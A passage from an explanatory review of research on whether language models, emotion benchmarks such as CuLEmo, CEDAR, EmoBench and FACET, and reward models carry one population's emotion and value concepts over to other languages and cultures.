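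Smaller languages respond less well. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters towards positive or negative text in 11 languages. They subtracted the average vector of unpleasant words from that of pleasant ones, using either an English word list or lists in all 11 languages. An attempt succeeded only if the text had the right sentiment and stayed in the right language. These are some of the success rates for Gemma 3, the most responsive model:

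| Language of the text | Lists in 11 languages | English list only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Indonesian | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Hausa | 58.9% | 54.6% |
| Javanese | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| Sundanese | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The low rates may arise because the model writes Sundanese badly or lapses into another language, rather than because Sundanese speakers have a different idea of what is pleasant. Laurent and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4.1, which judged the sentiment, may miss nuances in such languages. The similarity of the two columns isn't evidence of shared valence either, because the lists in other languages are automatic translations of the English one and keep its ratings. A Javanese word therefore counts as pleasant if its English counterpart does.

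*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors taken from a model doing emotion recognition in one language improved its performance in others. This suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms across languages, which would be useful where annotated text is scarce but could also carry one language's emotion categories into another.

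### A model in public use

Most of this research uses small models whose parameters anyone can download, but AI companies can examine the internal activations of their larger commercial models, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged its activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

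In the resulting map, fear was close to anxiety and joy was close to excitement. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated, the map's main axis correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and its second axis correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since much simpler language software might produce a similar map.

The vectors also influenced the model's choices. The researchers had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the results to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. But the 171 words are English and the model wrote the stories itself, so these vectors reflect what it associates with English words. A Spanish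 vector for *frustrado* might have different effects.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that such consistent, discrete representations fit poorly with findings that the same human emotion can appear as different patterns of brain activity. The consistency comes partly from the method, because averaging 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion however much the stories vary.

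### Less variation than people show

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared variation in models and people using answers instead of activations. Its benchmark has 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Readers imagine that something happened and that they felt a particular emotion, such as guilt. They then rate 17 aspects of the situation from 1 to 11, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The revised paper compares 72 people in the United States with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

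The models' ratings varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions than people's ratings did. A classifier predicting the emotion from the 17 ratings scored 0.26 with the human data and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' data, where 1 is perfect. The models also agreed with one another about each emotion more than groups of people did.

Some of that gap probably comes from the data. Each scenario had an average of only 3.7 usable human ratings per question, from whichever participants saw it, while each model rated all 270 scenarios. This makes the human data noisier, though the researchers report that their findings held up when they checked for sampling noise. The models' ratings also stayed more sharply divided when the scenarios didn't name the emotion.

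Asking a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality left the structure nearly unchanged. This doesn't establish that the models apply the same structure to everyone, because the measures were average distances within and between emotions. If a persona moved grief closer to regret and further from anxiety by equal amounts, those averages could stay the same. The human participants were also all in the United States, so their ratings can't be used to judge how much a model's ratings should change with nationality.

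### From a map to an answer

A model can encode a difference between populations without using it in its answers. The clearest evidence is about social norms, not emotions. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave three models English descriptions of situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the reference source, people there don't usually open gifts immediately.

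The models' free answers followed the documented norm 58% to 75% of the time when the prompt gave only the country, but only 16% to 43% of the time when it also stated the opposite norm. To test whether the models had lost the correct information, Arif and colleagues took cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly from the country alone. With the false norm in the prompt, Llama still answered 25.5% of these cases correctly and Gemma 17.6%. When the researchers stopped a few middle layers from reading the false statement, the rates rose to 66.0% and 73.2%.

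Blocking the statement in every layer restored even more correct answers, but that is nearly the same as deleting it from the prompt. The middle-layer result is more informative because blocking the false norm there restored correct answers even though the other layers still had access to it.

Arif and colleagues also found that models scored higher when choosing the right behaviour from two options (76% to 87%) than when producing it in a free answer (58% to 75%). Guessing accounts for nearly all of that gap. After the standard correction for guessing, the multiple-choice scores are 51%, 67% and 75%, compared with 58%, 63% and 75% for the same models' free answers.

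In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0% of the questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. Guessing can't explain this gap. "Fully correct" is a strict standard, though, so the other answers may have been partly right. Most models did no better in English than in Igbo, which suggests poor fluency in Igbo wasn't the main problem. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that recognise a cultural taboo when asked about it but fail to respect it in their answers.

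Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When they told it in English that it lived in Japan, it answered that it would feel nervous and anxious. When they asked in Japanese, its answer described a "fun and exciting experience", which annotators judged culturally inappropriate. GPT-4 had evidently learned something about Japan that the Japanese question didn't bring out. But the translation may be partly to blame, because it rendered "confront" as *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest between rivals.

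Models with similar emotion maps can still behave differently. Jeong found that the emotion maps of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, although one model gave way easily when challenged on facts and followed instructions inconsistently, while the other held its position and followed instructions consistently. Those traits have little to do with emotion, so it isn't surprising that the maps didn't predict them. A better test would compare how the two models respond to people who are grieving or frustrated.

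A model can also answer well when its map looks wrong. Cosine similarity uses every number in a vector, but an answer may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a model's vectors have just two numbers, one for anger and one for giving up. *Frustrado* is (4, 1), *enojado* ("angry") is (4, 0) and *desanimado* ("discouraged") is (0, 4). *Frustrado* then has a similarity of 0.97 with "angry" and only 0.24 with "discouraged", which is the English pattern. But if later layers predict giving up whenever the second number is above 0.5, the model will correctly predict that a frustrated Spanish speaker will give up. Researchers could test what the answer depends on by setting that number to zero and asking the question again, but they couldn't learn this from the map alone.

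## How emotion evaluations take on one population's categories

One question in a published emotion test asks how you would feel if you did not tip the waiter in a restaurant. The correct answer is "guilt" for the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, but "neutral" for Germany and the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4, told each time which country it lived in, answered "guilt" for all six.

The question comes from *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 400 questions that people in these six countries answered. One population's concepts can enter such a test at several points between the scenario and the score. Some of the resulting errors lower a model's score, and others raise it.

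### From a scenario to a score

The CuLEmo team wrote scenarios by hand, searched the web and prompted language models for ideas, and asked speakers of each language to propose events particular to their own country. People are more likely to think of asking about an unpaid tip if they live where tipping is customary. Elsewhere the natural answer is "neutral", so a model that answers "guilt" for every country is marked wrong there, while one that answers "neutral" to everything is marked right. GPT-4 did make a mistake, but the mistake was about tipping customs. An Emirati who feels nothing about an unpaid tip may have the same concept of guilt as an American.

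The team drafted the questions in English, ran them through Google Translate and had native speakers correct the results. Annotators then answered in their own language. If a translation was slightly off, the annotators and any model tested in that language saw the same altered question, so the error barely lowers the model's score. A translation error lowers the score more when a test reuses an answer key written in another language, because the model then reads a different question from the one the key was written for.

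CuLEmo has six labels: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. Its annotators had instructions to count shame as guilt. Merging the two means that a model can't lose points for confusing them, but also that the evaluation can't detect populations that distinguish them. Long lists penalise the model instead, since a near-synonym of the correct label usually scores zero. Some labels also have no exact equivalent in another language, such as "surprise" in Amharic. A fixed list can also create agreement that would be absent if people used their own words, as the experiments with faces and sounds showed.

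At least five native speakers answered each question, most of them recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. These workers may be more familiar with American habits than their neighbours are, which would move the answer key towards American answers and favour models that lean the same way. Annotators in different countries may also use the labels differently. For news of a place at medical school, the German answer is "neutral", while the other five countries have "joy". It's hard to believe that Germans feel nothing at such news. They may have reserved the other labels for strong emotions, or answered carelessly, but either way a model that answers "joy" loses a point it probably deserves.

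The majority vote then reduces these answers to one label. Suppose 60% of people in one country would feel guilty about the tip and 40% would feel nothing, and the figures are reversed in another country. The two countries' answer keys would be opposite, although their populations differ by only 20 percentage points. A model that always gives each country's most common answer would score 100%, while a model whose answers varied as people's do would be right only 60% of the time.

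When a judge model scores free-text replies, it gives higher scores to models whose writing style matches its preferences and lower scores to replies suited to people whose style it interprets wrongly.

### The same answers scored against several keys

After the majority vote, the share of questions on which two countries had the same label ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (Germany and the UAE, and Ethiopia and the UAE). These figures depend heavily on how often each country's annotators chose "neutral", which won 87% of questions in Germany and 58% in the UAE. If the two countries' labels were unrelated, both would still be "neutral" on about 50% of questions (0.87 × 0.58). So the 55% agreement between Germany and the UAE is barely better than chance, though no pair in the study agreed more often.

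Belay and colleagues also gave ten models the English questions without naming a country, then compared the models' answers with each country's answer key. Because only the key changed, this is an unusually clean test of whether the choice of population matters.

| Answers | American key | Mexican key | German key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 66% | 59% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 61% | 57% | 68% |
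| GPT-4 | 58% | 63% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 60% | 39% |
| "Neutral" every time | 50.5% | under 50.5% | 87% |

The models' ranking changes with the country whose answer key is used. GPT-4 comes sixth of the ten models on the American key and first on the Mexican one, and Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models, comes first on the German key. But answering "neutral" to every question would score higher than all ten on the German key, so a high score there mostly shows that a model often answers "neutral". Ministral probably gives that answer more often than GPT-4, which would help it on the American key, where half the answers are neutral, and hurt it on the Mexican key, where fewer are.

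Ministral and GPT-4 still swap places between the United States and Mexico when anger, fear, guilt and sadness count as one label. With only positive, negative and neutral labels, Ministral led by 0.70 to 0.67 for the United States and trailed by 0.65 to 0.72 for Mexico. The swap therefore doesn't seem to come from how Americans and Mexicans divide up unpleasant feelings. The two populations seem to differ mainly in whether an event provokes any feeling, or in how readily annotators report one.

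CuLEmo therefore shows that changing the answer key can change how models rank, but it doesn't show that concept structure caused the change. Even this evidence is rare, and nobody seems to have rescored a widely used emotion test with a second population's labels and published a comparison of the two rankings.

### Scenarios chosen for disagreement

Another benchmark, CEDAR, deliberately focuses on scenarios likely to have different answers in different cultures. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, with 14 emotion labels. Each language has translations of the same 1,566 scenarios, 400 with a picture, but its own answer key, supplied by native speakers.

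To build the text-only part, the team had GPT-4.5 turn material about customs and everyday ethics into about 42,000 short stories, each followed by a question about how the main character feels. They removed unsuitable stories and had three language models label the rest in every language. They then dropped any story on which the three models all disagreed within a language, or which received the same label in every language, leaving about 7,000. Finally, they grouped similar stories and kept from each group the one whose labels differed most in valence and arousal between languages, which left 1,166.

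The text items are roughly one in 36 of the original stories, and the team picked them because models predicted a disagreement. We therefore can't use how often the keys differ on these items to estimate how often they would differ on ordinary messages. The filter may also have missed real differences, because the team discarded any story that all three models labeled the same way in every language, even if people in two cultures would disagree about it.

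Human annotators did disagree across languages on some of the remaining stories. "Embarrassment" is the correct answer for 326 of the 1,166 text items in Japanese and 166 in English, while "contentment" is correct for 163 in Japanese and 264 in English. The counts for all 14 labels imply that at least 242 items (21%) have different answers in the two languages. The true number is probably much higher, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The Japanese word for "embarrassment" may cover a wider range of feelings than the English one, which would explain some of the gap.

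Fifteen of the 17 models scored highest in English on the text items. These are the scores for four of the stronger ones:

| Language | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Spanish | 34% | 53% | 53% | 45% |
| Arabic | 50% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| Hindi | 44% | 51% | 49% | 47% |
| Chinese | 48% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| Swahili | 38% | 46% | 38% | 50% |
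| Japanese | 30% | 36% | 37% | 43% |

Of the 17 models, Claude scored highest in English and GPT-4o scored highest in Japanese. Unlike the CuLEmo comparison, this one changes the language of the question as well as the answer key, so a model could do badly in Japanese because it misjudges what Japanese people feel or because it handles the task less well in Japanese.

One of the team's experiments suggests that the second explanation matters a great deal. Gemma 3 scored 48% in English and 30% in Japanese on the items with pictures. When Dai and colleagues kept the Japanese items but wrote the instructions in English, its score on them rose to 44%. Changing the instructions removed about three quarters of the gap, even though the Japanese annotators' answers stayed the same. They suggest that Japanese instructions may bring out stereotypes. A simpler possibility is that the model follows English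 instructions, or recognises English labels, more reliably.

Disagreement within each population also affects the scores. The annotators had produced a valid second label for 6,477 of the 8,162 text items across the seven languages. The team rescored four models, counting either of the two most popular labels as correct, and switched to macro F1, a measure that gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. In English, Claude had led GPT-4o by eight points, but after the rescoring GPT-4o led by 0.76 to 0.63. The new measure may explain part of that reversal. Still, the population was the same both times, so a ranking that reverses between two populations' answer keys isn't enough to prove that their concepts differ.

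### Feeling an emotion and showing it

A model can understand an emotion and still misjudge how openly people express it. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this using an earlier study of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express "engaging" emotions, which tie people together, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than "disengaging" ones, which assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans reported the reverse.

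Six models then answered the same survey as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, 190 times per question. All six expressed engaging emotions more strongly, whichever persona they were given. This matched the Latin Americans' answers and contradicted the European Americans', even though the models were presumably trained on far more text by European Americans. The match isn't good evidence that the models learned anything about Latin America, because a model that gave every persona strong feelings of friendliness and some guilt would also produce it. Most models also portrayed European Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans, the opposite of what people reported.

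The models had answered in Spanish when playing Latin Americans. Switching to English generally brought their answers closer to the human pattern, so some of the error came from the language of the survey. The models also gave nearly the same rating each time, whereas people's ratings varied widely.

Like the smiles of the Japanese students in front of the experimenter, these answers concern norms of expression rather than concept structure. Asking only how someone "would react" mixes the two. Asking separately what the person feels and what an observer would see would show which one the model gets wrong. To show that concept structure is responsible, researchers would need people who agree about what happened and how strongly the person reacted but still group the reaction with different emotions.

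### Answer keys written by experts

CuLEmo and CEDAR at least collected a separate answer key for each population, but EmoBench, a well-known test of emotional intelligence, has a single key for its English and Chinese versions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote its 400 multiple-choice questions, half about what someone feels and why, and half about the best thing to do or say. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also set the answers. For the questions about what to do or say, four of them divided points among the options, and the option with the highest average became the correct answer.

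The four agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but some of that agreement came from editing, because the team had rewritten options whenever two seemed equally good. The researchers worked in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, and translated one another's questions. Their answer key may be a compromise that suits bilingual academics better than people who speak only English or only Chinese.

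The human baseline has a similar problem. Applicants could take part only if their answers to six sample questions all matched the key. The team accepted 48 of 70 applicants and reports their age and gender but not their nationality. People who grouped emotions differently were more likely to fail the screening, and excluding them raises the human average and makes models look worse by comparison. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 60% in English and 54% in Chinese on the questions about feelings, but the test can't show whether Chinese speakers would have agreed with some of its answers that were marked wrong.

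Many of the questions probably carry little risk of this kind. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and a student who knows this gets an F. The options are disappointment, nervousness, pride and sadness, and only pride is pleasant, so anyone who follows the story can find the answer. The questions about what to say depend more on local manners. When Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is why their group keeps losing at video games, the correct answer is to joke back, not to apologize and promise to improve. People who value modesty among friends might choose the apology.

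Other tests use scenarios written by a language model. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues behind EQ-Bench's questions, according to the survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). This could favour models that portray emotional conversations much as GPT-4 does.

A newer test, FACET, shows what can happen when an answer key is reused in another language. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 480 items, which GPT drafted and a panel of seven psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and filtered. Three of FACET's tasks use a list of 62 emotions that the team selected partly for their relevance to Chinese. The English version has the same items and answers. One English item still describes a lonely newcomer to a big city who calls himself a "drifting waterweed".

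The table gives the average scores of the nine models on the five tasks with fixed answers.

| Task | Answer options | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a hidden emotion | 62 emotions | 47% | 29% |
| Recognise an open emotion | 62 emotions | 60% | 51% |
| Predict an emotion from a situation | 62 emotions | 48% | 43% |
| Judge the severity of a crisis | Five levels | 57% | 54% |
| Choose the best response to a dilemma | Several responses | 64% | 64% |

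The models' scores fell most in English on tasks that used the emotion list, and did not fall on average when the models chose a response. Poor English can't easily explain this pattern, which is what we would expect if the labels and answers fit Chinese usage better than English usage. Lv and colleagues instead stress that Chinese speakers often leave feelings implicit, and such hints may be lost in translation despite the team's checks. Giving the English items to English speakers would help decide between these explanations. If they also missed the expected answers, the problem would be the answer key rather than the models.

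### One score for several abilities

Lv and colleagues built FACET mainly to test whether emotional intelligence in models is a single ability. The models completed tasks with fixed answers and also replied to people in distress. A judge compared pairs of these replies for qualities such as empathy and naturalness, and the results were converted into Elo ratings.

GPT-5 came second of the nine models on the Chinese tasks with fixed answers, with 63%, but last in conversation. Kimi K2 came seventh on the fixed answers, with 52%, but second in conversation. Across all nine models, the two rankings correlate at −0.30 in Chinese and −0.32 in English. With so few models, neither figure is reliably different from zero, but there is no sign that models that name emotions correctly also give better support. One combined score would hide the difference between the two rankings, and the order of the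 models would depend on how much weight each part received.

Some of the contrast may reflect the difference between an answer key and a judge's preferences rather than between two abilities. Lv and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge after comparing several models with professional counsellors, and they valued its sensitivity to replies that were correct but formulaic. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge the person's feelings briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions, which this judge marked down. Long replies also needed a clearer advantage to win. A person who wanted practical advice might have preferred GPT-5, and nobody tested whether that preference varies between populations.

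Gemini was also one of the nine models being ranked. It came third in Chinese conversation and seventh in English, so its judging doesn't seem to have been biased much towards its own responses. But replacing it as judge with panels of Chinese and English speakers would show whether the conversation ranking reflects the preferences of anyone besides the counsellors and Gemini.

### Missed distress

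Misjudging a feeling matters most when a program screens for depression or suicide risk. In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (2024), Ali, Zhang and colleagues tested depression classifiers on Twitter users from seven countries. The classifiers did worse on users in the Global South than in the Global North. Pretrained language models did better than a simpler statistical method, but still had significant gaps in performance. This is direct evidence that such tools work less well for some populations, but it doesn't show why. Slang, dialect and a shortage of local training data could all have the same effect as a difference in concepts.

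Differences in how languages use pitch could make a speech classifier fail even if English and Mandarin speakers had identical concepts of sadness. According to *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026), the usual measures of pitch do not transfer between languages such as English and tonal languages such as Mandarin. Mandarin speakers use pitch to distinguish words, so they have less freedom to vary it with mood. Classifiers can also use signs such as a slower speaking rate, which accompanies depression in English, Spanish and Dutch.

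Norms of expression are a more likely problem for text classifiers. The survey *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a classifier may treat open talk of feelings as a sign of depression, which would make it fail where people value restraint. Clinical research suggests that patients in some Asian populations more often report bodily symptoms. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients first presented with bodily symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of white Australians. The usual explanation is that tiredness or pain is safer to mention where mental illness carries a stigma. If so, the patients may have much the same concept of depression but talk about it less.

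Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether language models reproduce this difference. They told five models to answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. With English prompts, only three of 30 combinations of model and format matched the clinical pattern. The models mostly chose the same symptoms for everyone, such as fatigue or low mood. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi brought the answers closer to the pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations, as we would expect if language made no difference overall. However, one model improved consistently.

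Sakai and colleagues studied imaginary patients, so their results don't show that a model would miss depression in a real one. A model that can't imitate a Japanese patient's choice of symptoms might still recognise depression when a Japanese patient complains of exhaustion.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models detected depression or suicidal thoughts in eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, scored between 0.84 and 0.95, often matching or beating earlier systems built for the purpose. Smaller models did much worse.

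Translating the posts into English and back lowered the scores. Raihan and colleagues report that the loss varied by language, but GPT-4o's step-by-step score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections. That is oddly regular for such different languages, so the comparison between languages needs repeating. The general drop still suggests that developers shouldn't rely on translated posts when they can get original ones.

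High scores on these collections don't rule out the failure that the clinical research suggests. A post usually enters such a collection because someone has read it and recognised distress. People who mention only headaches and poor sleep may never be labelled as depressed, and then a classifier can miss them without lowering its score. A better test would start with people in two populations whom clinicians had diagnosed, and compare how many the classifier missed in each. Researchers could then check whether those it missed were the ones who had described their distress in bodily terms.

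## How value learning can carry one population's concepts to another

Value learning uses people's judgements to train a system, so the concepts behind those judgements can affect what the system does. A poor answer key, by contrast, makes a model's score wrong without changing the model.

### From judged cases to new ones

People can judge only some of the cases a system will meet. From these judgments, the system learns to give each case a reward, a number for how good or bad it is. It gives a new case a reward close to those of the judged cases it most resembles.

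Suppose two populations agree that taking a bribe is immoral (−1.0) and that interrupting a speaker is bad manners (−0.2). Nobody has judged spitting on the street, so the system takes a weighted average:

reward for spitting = (weight of bribery × −1.0) + (weight of interrupting × −0.2)

The first population sees spitting as a lapse of manners, much like interrupting. With weights of 0.1 for bribery and 0.9 for interrupting, the reward is −0.28. The second population sees spitting as closer to bribery, perhaps because both show contempt for the public. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is −0.68. These weights are illustrative, but students in Beijing did call spitting immoral far more often than Western students did.

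If some other act scores −0.5, a system with the first weights will rank spitting as less wrong than that act, while a system with the second weights will rank it as more wrong. Both systems reproduce every judgement they learned from, so checking them on those cases can't reveal which population's similarities they use. Asking the second population about spitting would correct that case, but the same error could recur with littering or jumping a queue.

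Developers of language models usually learn the reward from comparisons. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs, learns scores that fit their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73%. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. A reward model has no explicit weights like 0.1 and 0.9. Its similarities are implicit in its internal representations, and it acquired most of those from text before it was trained on any annotator's choices.

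A single score also doesn't show why an act is bad. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that reducing values to one number discards information about how they relate to each other. In the spitting example, −0.68 could mean moderately harmful or extremely rude, and a system that keeps only the number can't tell which to look for in the next case.

### Whether concepts must come before values

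Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a system can't reliably learn people's values if it ignores their concepts. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they represent the situation.
2. People who want different things can therefore behave in the same way, if they also represent the situation differently.
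3. A system that assumes people represent the situation accurately will explain their behaviour entirely by what they want.
4. Such a system can infer the wrong values, so it must also work out people's concepts.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by going through a building, which she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

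Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance a system can lose by ignoring a person's representation:

maximum loss = γ / (1 − γ)² × largest reward × mismatch

The mismatch is the greatest difference between how the world works and how the person thinks it works. The symbol γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. At γ = 0.5 the first factor is 2, and at γ = 0.9 it is 90, so a small misunderstanding could lead to a large loss when distant consequences matter. The formula describes the worst case, so the actual loss may be smaller.

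The researchers then tested two programs on simulated walkers in simple mazes. One program inferred only which goal the walker preferred, while the other also inferred whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts. In one difficult scenario, the preferred goal was often reachable only by a shortcut the walker hadn't noticed. The first program confidently chose the wrong goal, while the second chose correctly, as did 70% of 100 human participants. Across four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the second program's and 0.757 with the first's. Four data points can't establish much about that difference, so the difficult scenario is better evidence.

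However, Alice lacks a fact that a passer-by could tell her, while two populations that group spitting differently may know all the same facts. Premise 1 still applies to them, but the maze experiment doesn't test that kind of difference. "Prerequisite" is also too strong for the result, because the successful program inferred concepts and values together, from the same behaviour. The researchers gave it only two possible representations to choose from.

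*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) has an example closer to the cultural problem, in which an adult and a young child divide juice between a tall glass and a wide one. The child thinks the tall glass holds more, even after watching someone pour in equal amounts. The two could agree that equal shares are fair and still disagree about whether these shares are equal. The paper adds that training on human feedback changes a model's behaviour, but that nobody knows exactly how this affects its concepts. However, the paper mostly treats human concepts as a single target, which leaves open whose concepts a system should learn.

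### Experiments with similarity

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the extension of rewards by similarity more directly. They first asked which errors in similarity do the most damage. In a simple case, two known acts have rewards *y*₁ and *y*₂ and a similarity of *p* to each other, and the new act has a similarity of *g* to both:

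reward for the new act = *g* × (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

If both known acts score −1, *p* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.6, the new act scores −0.80. A system that wrongly sets *g* to 0.4 gives it −0.53. Getting *p* wrong by the same amount, at 0.3, gives −0.92, which is a smaller error. Wynn and colleagues show more generally, under simplifying assumptions, that the similarities between known and new acts matter most. Those are the similarities that differ in the spitting example.

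The experiment used 50 short descriptions of acts, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of acts, and others rated each act for morality and nine other qualities. A simple learning program took its similarities from one of 20 language models, learned the rewards of 25 acts by trial and error, then had to choose among the other 25.

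The program chose more moral acts when the language model's similarities were closer to people's. Across the models, the correlation was 0.77 for pairs of one known act and one new act, and 0.50 for pairs of known acts, as the researchers' theory predicted. With human similarities, the program took an average of 18 immoral acts in the second stage, compared with 438 in a control that based similarities on the length of the descriptions.

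The experiment shows that similarities affect what a system learns, but it did not measure how much harm another population's similarities would do. English-speaking Americans supplied all the human ratings. The language models' similarities correlated with the Americans' at only 0.06 to 0.40, whereas English and Korean speakers' ratings of emotion concepts correlated at 0.72. Populations may differ more on moral acts than on emotions, but two human populations probably still agree with each other more than most of these models did with the Americans.

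The effect was also much weaker when nine chatbots chose acts themselves instead of supplying similarities. The correlation with reward fell to 0.1, partly because most of the chatbots hardly ever chose an immoral act. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so a list with moral judgments as obvious as stealing being wrong and buying coffee being fine would be an even weaker test today.

### The same judgements, different rewards

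*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from full-sized reward models. The researchers trained reward models on identical human comparisons, starting from different base language models. They then had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

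Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words for individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words for love and relationships. The same difference appeared in ten published reward models, and in the base models' word probabilities before training on preferences. One developer trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same comparisons, and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

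More human data reduced the difference. In the team's experiments, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team trained Llama and Gemma reward models with a different method, and these still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

This is the best evidence that two systems can learn from the same judgements and generalize from them differently. It doesn't show that the difference matches one between human populations, since neither Llama nor Gemma represents a population. The reward models may also differ in how they rank values rather than in how they group them. One model could rank love above freedom and the other could do the reverse, even if both group each word with the same concepts.

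### What people in different countries prefer

Two large collections of preferences show how much people's judgements vary. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect".

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this movement could be noise, since the ranking also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. In the American sample, even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four, compared with 25% by random choice.

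Kirk and colleagues also simulated different groups choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, non-white Americans were worse off on average than when a representative sample chose. So who chooses can affect who benefits, at least when the choice is among finished models.

The second collection, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, along with a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries. For everyday requests, survey respondents chose among answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards survival or self-expression, the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

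People within each country varied widely, but the two axes did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were about everyday matters such as travel and writing, not abortion or religion. The 21 models they tested in English varied much less than people did. They leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive answers, and covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

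That uniformity can affect a reward before any annotator chooses a reply. If someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, annotators can't express that preference. With ordinary sampling, a set of four candidates included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time.

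Most of this disagreement looks like a difference in priorities. Two people can recognise the same reply as religious and disagree about whether they want it. The researchers decided which answers counted as traditional or secular and used the same labels in every country. If Indian respondents saw an answer labelled secular as traditional, the survey would record the wrong preference and miss the difference in concepts. PRISM has a similar limitation, because a rating of a whole answer doesn't show how the rater interpreted it.

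Preferences alone aren't evidence that two countries group values differently. Community Alignment could help show whether they do, since annotators explained 44% of their choices. Researchers could check whether people in the two countries describe the same answer differently, for example as respectful in one and evasive in the other.

### Tests in other languages and cultures

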